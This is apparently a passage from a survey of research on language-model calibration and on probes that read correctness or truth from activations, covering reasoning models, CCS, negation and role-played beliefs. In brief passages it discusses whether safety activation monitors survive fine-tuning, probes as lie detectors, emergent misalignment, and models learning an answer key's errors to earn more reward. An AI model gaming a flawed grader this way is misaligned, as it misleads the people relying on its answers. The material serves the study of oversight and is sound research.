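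*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that most of the errors remaining after calibration training had become low-confidence ones. It concluded that training made better use of a signal already present in the pretrained model. If so, the reward mainly teaches the model to report that signal.

### Figures for recent commercial models

Results for the leading commercial models can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, but they do show whether the overconfidence of 2025 persists.

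*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter the exact wording of well-known books. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

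Guessing at random with 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its stated confidence did somewhat separate right answers from wrong ones. The unknowable questions make this easier, since a model only has to recognise them and write 25%. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so here too extra reasoning did not help beyond standard effort.

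*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating, its error was only 0.008. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time but was much better calibrated than Gemini 3, which had an error of 0.27. A model that was always nearly certain would have had an error close to 0.6 at 41% accuracy, so at least one reasoning model's stated confidence drops when the problems get hard.

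GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like the models of 2025. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it gave all 123 of its scored answers in the main condition a confidence rating between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right. When the evidence was harder to find, it rated 118 of 123 answers in that range, and 81.4% of those 118 were right. Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more on the same questions.

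## Internal signs of correctness in reasoning-trained models

In the experiments of Damani et al., the stated confidence of a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward gave no information about which of its answers were right, but the probabilities of its answer tokens did. A model's activations may likewise contain information about correctness that its stated confidence does not reflect. Since 2025, researchers have trained probes on reasoning models to look for this information, but most of these probes do not predict whether a statement is true.

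### Truth of a statement, correctness of an answer

A truth probe's labels depend only on the facts, so they are the same for every model. A correctness probe's labels depend on the model's own answers, so two models that answer the same question differently can get different labels.

A correctness probe can do well without any representation of truth. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 35% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a question is hard would have an AUROC of 0.83. It would also be perfectly calibrated if it gave every easy question a score of 0.95 and every hard one 0.35. But it would give identical scores to a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question, which a truth probe is supposed to tell apart.

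Some probes predict a model's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that a linear probe on single tokens did only slightly better than chance at this, and that probes combining information from many tokens did better. A probe's success at this task is not evidence that it detects truth, because a model can be firmly committed to a wrong answer.

### Probing answers in the middle of the reasoning

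In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained correctness probes on six models. Five were DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, was the only one that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, reconsiders it and tries again, so one response can contain several answers. To separate them, the researchers split the reasoning into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer in each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. They then recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of each chunk and trained a small network to predict whether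 the chunk's answer was right. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, the selected probe was linear.

The questions came from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder competition exam) and KnowLogic (logic puzzles). The table shows each probe's accuracy and calibration error on test questions from the same dataset it was trained on.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K ECE | MATH accuracy | MATH ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | KnowLogic accuracy | KnowLogic ECE |
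|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
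| QwQ-32B | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The probes' accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most models were usually right or usually wrong on a given dataset. In the training data, 84% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answers on GSM8K were right, so labeling every answer right would have been about 84% accurate, compared with 89% for the probe. On KnowLogic, only 21% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers were right, so labeling every answer wrong would have beaten its probe. The probes were trained with extra weight on the rarer label, which lowers accuracy on imbalanced data, so AUROC is a fairer measure.

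Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.7 for all the probes, although their figure for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic is 0.67. The same model scored 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME. The best-known result is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's AUROC of more than 0.9 on AIME, but it was measured on 104 answers to 25 problems. Answers to the same problem tend to share a label, so the effective sample is probably much smaller than 104. The researchers also dropped problems on which the model exceeded the length limit, and those may well have been the hardest.

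The probes' scores were fairly well calibrated. The paper reports calibration errors below 0.1, which is true of 18 of the 24 probes. The other six have errors of 0.10 to 0.14, mostly on AIME. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the error is only 0.03, but at the default cut-off the probe classified 99% of the right answers and nearly all of the wrong ones as right.

### Transfer between tasks

Some of the probes also worked on question sets they weren't trained on. The table gives their AUROCs, with the training set first in each heading.

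| Model | GSM8K to MATH | MATH to GSM8K | MATH to AIME | MATH to KnowLogic | KnowLogic to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
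| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH, in all the distilled models. In QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH performed close to chance on GSM8K, though it did well on AIME and KnowLogic. One model is too little evidence to attribute this failure to reinforcement learning. QwQ's mistakes on GSM8K may just be hard to detect, since even the probe trained on GSM8K missed nearly all of them.

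Calibration transferred much less well than discrimination. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the KnowLogic probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on AIME but a calibration error of 0.31. The MATH probe's calibration error on AIME was 0.28, likely in part because the model answered 77% of the MATH training questions correctly but only 35% of the AIME questions. A probe fitted to the higher rate will overrate answers on a harder exam. The scores therefore separate right from wrong answers fairly generally, but a score of 0.8 corresponds to different accuracy on different tests.

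### Did reasoning training create the signal?

To test whether the signal depends on reasoning training, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes a short solution and stops. On MATH, this probe was considerably worse at classifying answers and less well calibrated than the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, even when they tested the R1-Distill probe only on final answers. They suggest that training on long reasoning texts strengthens a model's ability to check its own work, but say the exact origin of this ability is unclear.

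The comparison has several weaknesses. The instruct model gave one answer per problem, so its probe had about 1,000 training examples, against more than 6,000 for the distilled model. The two probes also worked on very different text. By the end of a long solution, the distilled model has often rechecked its answer in writing, and activations that summarise those checks would help a probe. Researchers could test this by feeding the distilled model's solutions to the instruct model and probing the instruct model's activations. If that probe did equally well, the text would explain the difference, rather than how the model represents correctness.

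Models without reasoning training also appear to carry the signal. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that decoded correctness from both instruction-tuned models and a distilled reasoning model. Steering two of the instruction-tuned models along the probe's direction did not consistently make them more accurate, which suggests that the probe detected a symptom of errors, not a cause.

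Zhang and colleagues also used their probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning early. When the model stopped at the first answer the probe scored above 0.85, it used about 24% fewer tokens on MATH and got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% when it ran to the end. At a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about five points less accurate than using the probe, for a similar number of tokens. They conclude that the model encodes correctness but fails to exploit it. The probe's scores do help decide when to stop, but the probe was fitted with an answer key, and the experiment doesn't show that the model could use the same information without one.

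### How much the text already gives away

Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparison with a classifier that uses only the text, which would show how much the activations add. Subhnil and colleagues made that comparison on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, run in thinking mode on hard mathematics problems. Their text classifier used eleven features, including how often the model checked or abandoned its work, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while a probe on the activations reached 0.81 for both. The difference was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum that would count.

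They then asked what kinds of error the probe catches. From many points along each failed solution, they had the model finish the problem several times and counted how often it succeeded. This sorts failures into three groups. In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even from the beginning. In a near miss, it could still have succeeded from every point tested, but this attempt went wrong. In the remaining cases, which the paper calls PITs, success was possible until one step made it practically impossible. A typical example is a sign error that the model never notices.

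At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe for the larger model classified 81% of PITs as correct but only 47% of near misses. It classified capability gaps as correct about as often as PITs. Part of the difference between PITs and near misses came from problem difficulty, solution length and similar variables. Controlling for these left a difference of 12.5 percentage points in the larger model and 3.7 in the smaller.

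This pattern is hard to explain if the probe detects whether an answer is true, because all these answers are equally wrong. The probe plausibly responds partly to how settled the model is on its answer. After a fatal mistake, further attempts nearly always fail, and the model may continue to its wrong conclusion without hesitation. In a near miss, further attempts could still succeed or fail. A second probe, trained on success rates, gave PITs lower scores than near misses, so the activations can support either ordering. However, that probe's training target itself separates the two groups, and the two probes also differed in other ways.

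Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the step at which a PIT became unrecoverable, which tends to come about 70% to 75% of the way through a solution. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find these steps did not beat a rule based only on the solution's length in any of ten runs. In the larger model, the single probe they tested did worse than the rule, but an average of several probes beat it under one of two training settings. The researchers note that they estimated the steps from few repeated attempts, that for about half of the solutions the stored activations for the final step came from an earlier one, and that all the models belong to one family. A better probe might still succeed.

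### Movement in the activations

A probe trained on labelled answers can learn shortcuts from the labels. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, avoided training altogether and measured how much a model's activations move as it writes. For each token, they compute how far each layer's activations have moved since the previous token. They then average over the layers, giving most weight to layers that change the activations most relative to the layer below:

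score = average over tokens of Σ w(layer) × movement(layer)

Suppose a model has two layers, whose changes relative to the layer below are 1 and 2. Applying a softmax to these changes gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the layers have moved 3 and 5 units since the previous token, this token contributes 0.27 × 3 + 0.73 × 5 = 4.46.

They first compared Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen3, the activations moved more during correct solutions than during incorrect ones, especially near the end and on mathematical and scientific questions. In Llama, the difference was small. In a larger comparison on MATH problems, the score separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.74 in Qwen3-8B and 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

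However, counting tokens predicted correctness about as well. The count had an AUROC of 0.70 in Qwen3-8B and 0.71 in Qwen3-4B, where the movement score reached 0.69. The count also predicted correctness in the Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.79, although the movement of the activations did not. Among Qwen3-4B solutions of similar length, the movement score still had some predictive value, so it does not only reflect length.

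The models in these comparisons differ in size, design and training, which Furuya and Tanimura acknowledge confounds the results. Their comparison within one family is more useful. The average score rose from the base Qwen3-4B to the post-trained version with thinking off, and rose again with thinking on. But fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on reasoning texts steadily lowered the score, while accuracy on its training problems rose slightly. So the score doesn't simply follow correctness, and Furuya and Tanimura interpret it as a sign of how much computation a problem requires.

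### Following a probe through reinforcement learning

Comparisons of finished models can't show when a signal appeared during training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested probes across the public checkpoints of the OLMo family. These probes detect which task is bound to which entity, not whether a statement is true. Each prompt contains a list of entity-task pairs, distracting text, and a question about which task belongs to one of the entities. They use the probe to predict the correct task from the activations at the end of the question.

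On OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953, and the model's wrong answers fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. Later training changed little. The model gave 49 wrong answers after preference tuning with DPO and 48 after RLVR, and probe accuracy stayed nearly constant. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this doesn't establish which stage formed the representation. The base model's 0.787 was already far above chance, so fine-tuning may mostly have made existing information easier to read.

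They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from the RL-Zero line through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding problems. With ten pairs in the prompt, the model's accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint and tested on held-out examples showed no trend. The fall is modest for a test of about 300 questions, roughly two standard errors if the checkpoints answered independent samples. The researchers note that the lack of a detectable trend does not prove that the information stayed constant.

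In another measurement on the coding-reward checkpoints, a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The refitted probe's fall is hard to reconcile with the absence of a trend, unless the two tests used different numbers of pairs or different examples. Either way, the frozen probe lost about twice as much as the refitted one, so it missed some information that a refitted probe could still read. The researchers decline to say how much of the loss came from the direction rotating and how much from information disappearing. The scripts and raw data behind the post-training results are not yet public, so others can't check them.

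Ravulapalli and Chadha also explain why a probe that succeeds on a model's errors does not prove that the model's output has lost the information about the correct answer. Suppose a model always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. It always chooses A, yet B's score is enough to identify the right answer. In a test on the last checkpoint of a smaller model, they detected no advantage in reading the final activations over reading the scores of the candidate answers. The same caution applies to claims that reasoning models encode correctness and fail to use it.

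Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, came closer to probing for the truth of a given statement. They took grade-school problems that OLMo-2-1B had solved, altered one early step in each solution (by adding 3 to a number, for example), and had the model continue from there. At each of 13 checkpoints during RLVR, they trained a new probe to distinguish the altered solutions from the originals, using activations at a later step that depended on the altered one.

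For the added 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840. Meanwhile, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. A control probe distinguished early from late checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but was near chance on the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its representation of errors.

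The experiment does not fully support the conclusion. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the study has no measurement from before it began. The margin of error on each AUROC was about 0.04, which could hide a small improvement, and the training changed behaviour only slightly. Bangera and Gupta predict that error probes from the base model should keep working throughout RLVR, but they did not test this because they refitted their probes at every checkpoint.

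### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which is to train a truth probe on a base model and apply it unchanged to a successor trained by reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues transferred a truth probe from a base model to supervised and instruct versions, but not to a reasoning model. Tsatsos studied distilled models and harmful requests, and the project's reinforcement-learning checkpoints had barely changed. Ravulapalli and Chadha did apply a frozen probe from a base model after reinforcement learning, and it lost accuracy, but it was a binding probe that decoded pairs written in the prompt rather than truth.

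Evidence from other kinds of model update gives little reason to assume that a frozen probe will still work. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two instruct models and then tested them on modified versions of those models. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of tests, and in 54% when combined with quantization. Refitting the probes recovered most of the loss, so the signal had usually moved rather than disappeared.

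The damage depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, probes for private information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos also trained probes on XSTest, so they may have transferred well partly because their target was unusually robust. Duan tested no reinforcement learning updates and no truth probes.

Results from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may also be a poor guide to RLVR. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., 2025) found that SFT and DPO spread a model's activations over more dimensions, whereas RLVR compressed them into fewer.

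The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models would suit the missing test because they go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Running a frozen and a refitted truth probe on each checkpoint would show whether the base model's truth direction still works, and measuring how far the activations had moved would show how hard the test was. The probes should cover many layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the depth at which truth becomes linearly readable depends on whether a statement needs only recall or several steps of reasoning. In early layers, the directions mainly reflected whether a sentence was negated. If reinforcement learning changed the layer at which a model works out an answer, a probe fixed at one layer could fail even though truth remained readable a few layers away.

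## What these comparisons can and cannot show about what a feature represents

Even if a base model's truth probe still worked perfectly after reinforcement learning, its direction might represent common opinion rather than truth. For example, common opinion might be correct about 900 of 1,000 statements. For this case, the table compares a direction that follows opinion perfectly with one that follows truth but makes random errors on 15% of statements.

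| Direction | Correct on the 900 agreed statements | Correct on the 100 disputed statements | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows opinion perfectly | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Follows truth, with 15% random errors | 765 | 85 | 85% |

The opinion direction makes the better truth probe. If later training doesn't change that direction, a frozen probe transfers perfectly, scoring 90% on every checkpoint. It scores 100% on 900 of the statements, so the difference between opinion and truth shows up only on the 100 disputed ones. Researchers usually leave such statements out because they want labels that nobody would question.

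Mistaken labels can make this worse. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe learns to predict the label, which may differ from the truth. If the labelers hold the common opinion about all 1,000 statements, a direction that tracks that opinion scores 100%, while one that tracks the truth perfectly scores 90%.

Calibration has the same weakness. Suppose 80% of the texts that answer a question give the same false answer. A base model that gives this answer a probability of 0.8 is calibrated to the text. Its average loss is 0.50, while a model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 1.86. But 0.8 is not the probability that the answer is true. Over many questions like this, the model's confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error against the true answers is 0.8.

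A mixed set of questions can hide the problem completely. Suppose the popular answer has an 80% share on each of 100 questions and is right on 80 of them. A model that gives this answer with confidence 0.8 each time is 80% accurate, so its calibration error is zero, even though it is underconfident by 0.2 on the 80 questions where the popular answer is right and overconfident by 0.8 on the 20 where it is wrong.

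### What a surviving direction would be about

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another, and their accounts treat a direction that survives post-training differently.

Informational accounts hold that a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. They imply that the opinion direction in the example represents opinion, because it matches opinion on all 1,000 statements and truth on only 900. But it varies equally with both on a test set without disputed statements, so successful transfer to such a set isn't evidence for one over the other. These accounts also have trouble explaining error. If the direction represents opinion, it is correct on the disputed statements. It is wrong on them only if its function is to represent truth, and covariation alone doesn't give it a function.

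Historical or functional accounts of representation, such as the philosopher Ruth Millikan's, allow a feature to misrepresent something. Frogs have cells that respond to any small, dark, moving thing, including a thrown pellet. On a historical account, the cells represent food because catching food explains why frogs evolved them, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error.

Training plays the role of evolution here, because pretraining keeps whatever lowers the prediction loss. A feature that tracks truth should help, since most writers describe the same world, but where most of them share a mistake, a feature that tracks what they write helps more. A model can lower its loss further by distinguishing careful writers from careless ones, and a feature that tracks what careful writers would say would come closer to tracking truth.

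On this account, a direction's survival through reasoning training adds little evidence about what it represents, because the direction may persist after it stops being useful, as a vestigial organ can. To show that reasoning training had given the direction a new function, researchers would have to show that it helped the model earn reward.

Even then, it might serve to match the answer key, which people also write. Suppose a key to 1,000 questions is wrong on 20 of them because its writers shared a common misconception. A model that always gives the true answer earns 980 rewards, 20 fewer than a model that follows the key. A model can learn these errors because they follow popular belief and are therefore predictable, unlike random slips. Grading by a program that computes a sum or checks a formal proof depends much less on opinion, although people still choose the problems.

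On use-based accounts, what a direction represents depends on how the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a forecaster whose uncle's stock tips are always wrong. The forecaster reverses every tip and so makes accurate forecasts, but these aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information from a model's activations even if the model never uses it as information about truth.

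On this kind of account, the steering results of Du and colleagues matter more than their probe accuracies. But they measured the choice between TRUE and FALSE, and a feature for "people would accept this" should also influence that choice.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) combines parts of these accounts into four conditions, each a matter of degree, that a representation should meet to count as a belief. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires it to be logically consistent and to give the same result when a sentence is rephrased. Uniformity requires one method of reading it to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on it when producing text, as a believer relies on beliefs.

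The evidence for accuracy is good, within the limits of the test sets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain Marks and Tegmark's results, using a classifier trained on short word sequences with no access to the model. The classifier scored close to chance on most of the sets. When trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish words, it had an accuracy of 0.49, against 0.97 for the probes on both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model.

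Results were worse on a harder pair of sets. When trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, the wording classifier scored 0.00, the smaller model's probe 0.07 and the larger model's probe 0.55. A probe that detected whether the first number was larger would get every "smaller than" statement wrong, so the smaller model's probe had probably learned something close to that. The larger model's higher score fits Marks and Tegmark's argument that a more abstract notion of truth emerges in larger models, though 0.55 is barely better than guessing.

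A probe's accuracy can't show that a feature represents truth itself, as Herrmann and Levinstein stress, because researchers can measure accuracy only on settled claims. They can't test a probe on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", for example, although people would like to know how a model represents it. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that coincide with truth on the claims that can be tested, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert", the second of which is close to assertability.

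Sets of true and false statements also leave out statements that are neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds this third class and reports a case in which a probe built from a difference of averages labeled such statements true or false, even though a statistical rule allowed it to abstain.

### Negation, and what a probe has to pass

Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural network probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B, using statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", keeping the best of ten probes for each test. The table gives the probes' accuracy on scientific facts.

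| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

Results for statements about companies were similar. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had found some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but does not generalize to even slightly different cases.

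The best reply is that the probes had mixed a truth direction with another one. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a description of activations that it credits to a researcher named Bürger:

activation = μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Suppose a statement's activation is μ + τt_G + τp t_P, where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while the separation along t_P reverses under negation. Let t_G be (1, 0), t_P be (0, 1.5) and μ be zero. True affirmative statements are then at (1, 1.5) and false ones at (−1, −1.5), so a probe trained only on these has the direction (2, 3). A true negated statement is at (1, −1.5) and scores 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, so the probe labels it false. A false negated statement scores +2.5 and is labeled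 true, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second coordinate of the probe's direction cancels, and the probe classifies both kinds correctly.

This would explain accuracies below chance. It may also explain why adding negations helped so little, since Levinstein and Herrmann added only 550 to about 16,000 affirmative statements. Their probes weren't restricted to a single direction, so they could in principle have learned the exception, but negations were only 3% of the data, so learning it would have reduced the training loss very little.

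*Truth is Universal* directly addresses the negation result. It reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. In *Social Priors*, the direction t_G had an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements.

So negation is no longer a strong objection to truth directions. But passing the negation test rules out only one alternative, that the direction represents "true and contains no negation". A direction that represents opinion also passes, because anyone who accepts that the earth orbits the sun rejects the negated sentence.

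### Other tests of coherence

Testing a direction on statements joined with "and" or "or" could distinguish truth from majority opinion more sharply. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 accept claim A, 60 accept claim B, and only 20 accept both. A direction that followed majority opinion would score A as true, B as true and "A and B" as false, which no direction that followed truth could do.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on such combinations in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on single facts also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions. They did better on conjunctions for three of the topics, and the paper suggests that disjunctions may be harder for the model to judge. Alternatively, an assertability feature might give a low score to a sentence like "Paris is in France or the giraffe is a crustacean", which is true but which people would rarely say. The result is too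 general to distinguish between these explanations. The combined facts were also simple, so the case of the 60 people never arose.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) disputes that probes are robust to phrasing, arguing that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

Researchers have also tried to use coherence to find truth without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It looks for a probe whose scores for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to one and lie far from a half. The loss for each pair is

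(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach the minimum CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every pair. The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes did learn something similar in two of three layers, where they mainly separated negated sentences from affirmative ones and were hardly better than chance at telling true sentences from false ones.

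### Whose view a probe picks up

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what unsupervised probes find in practice, mostly on DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. In one experiment, each prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose opinion everyone copies, gave a review, and said that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes stopped predicting the review's sentiment and predicted Alice's opinion instead. In a plot of the activations, the reviews still separated by sentiment, but less prominently than by Alice's opinion.

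In another experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answers about companies. Other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the right answer.

These results are more a reason for caution about the method than evidence that models lack a truth feature. A supervised probe worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answers could still be recovered. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe in the film experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not an opinion.

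An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically. This seems to conflict with the finding by Chen and colleagues that post-training strengthened the effect of a user's opinion, but Alice is a character, not the user, and the models are quite different.

Farquhar and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, which comes closer than most datasets to testing common misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, the unsupervised probes did poorly in Chinchilla, but they improved when the prompt asked for literal answers free of popular myths. Farquhar and colleagues treat that instruction as irrelevant to the model's knowledge. But it also prompts the model to predict what a careful speaker would say instead of a typical one, so the probes may have improved because the prominent feature represented the right answer for that speaker.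 The supervised probe's success on these questions is encouraging, but it was trained on TruthfulQA's own labels and could have learned the style of debunking answers. A probe trained only on plain facts would provide a better test.

Context affects supervised probes too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a related sentence before the one a probe was scoring. For example, a statement that New York is in the northern hemisphere came before an answer about when its days are shortest. In other versions, they marked the first sentence "incorrect", replaced it with an unrelated one, or filled it with random characters.

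Marking the first sentence incorrect separates models that take what the text asserts as given from models that rely on their own judgement of that sentence. Suppose the probe assigns the answer a value of 0.5 on its own and 0.8 after the affirmed sentence. If the value is 0.3 after the sentence marked incorrect, the model is following the text, whereas if it is 0.8 again, the model is ignoring the label. No probe can satisfy both expectations, so the researchers scored violations of each separately.

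The probes generally responded to relevant context, but they often responded to irrelevant context too. The kinds of error varied with the layer, the data and the model, and the models included OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. If a probe's score for a sentence depends on what the previous sentence asserted, the probe may track "true according to this text". That isn't necessarily a fault, since readers also use context, but the score for a statement on its own may be a poor guide to how the probe behaves in a conversation.

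### Falsehoods that people used to believe

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate truth from endorsement. They had a language model write false statements that people in a given period would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, and, for comparison, false statements on the same topics that the same people would have rejected. They then applied a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements to Llama 3.3 70B.

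True statements that people of the period accepted scored +0.41 on average. Falsehoods they believed scored −1.10, and falsehoods they rejected scored −0.97. Past acceptance therefore did not raise a falsehood's score. A new probe could separate the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2% accuracy, so the model does represent who would have endorsed what. The average scores are more convincing evidence that this probe and the truth probe measure different things than their cosine similarity of −0.003, because Ying and colleagues found near-zero similarity between probes that transferred almost perfectly.

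Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to play the believers, using 300 replies in a character's voice. The model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the probe's score for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. When challenged on these claims, the model stood by them 14% of the time. So the probe wasn't just tracking what the model would say in its current role, which counts against one version of assertability.

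Deeper training had larger effects. Open Character Training, which uses DPO followed by fine-tuning on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the score by 0.124, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. In a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice until it became broadly malicious (emergent misalignment), scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

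This rules out that the probe tracks whether someone somewhere would have accepted a statement. It doesn't rule out that the probe tracks what people accept now, because hardly anyone believes in the aether today, and truth and present-day consensus agree on nearly every statement in the study.

### Uniformity and use

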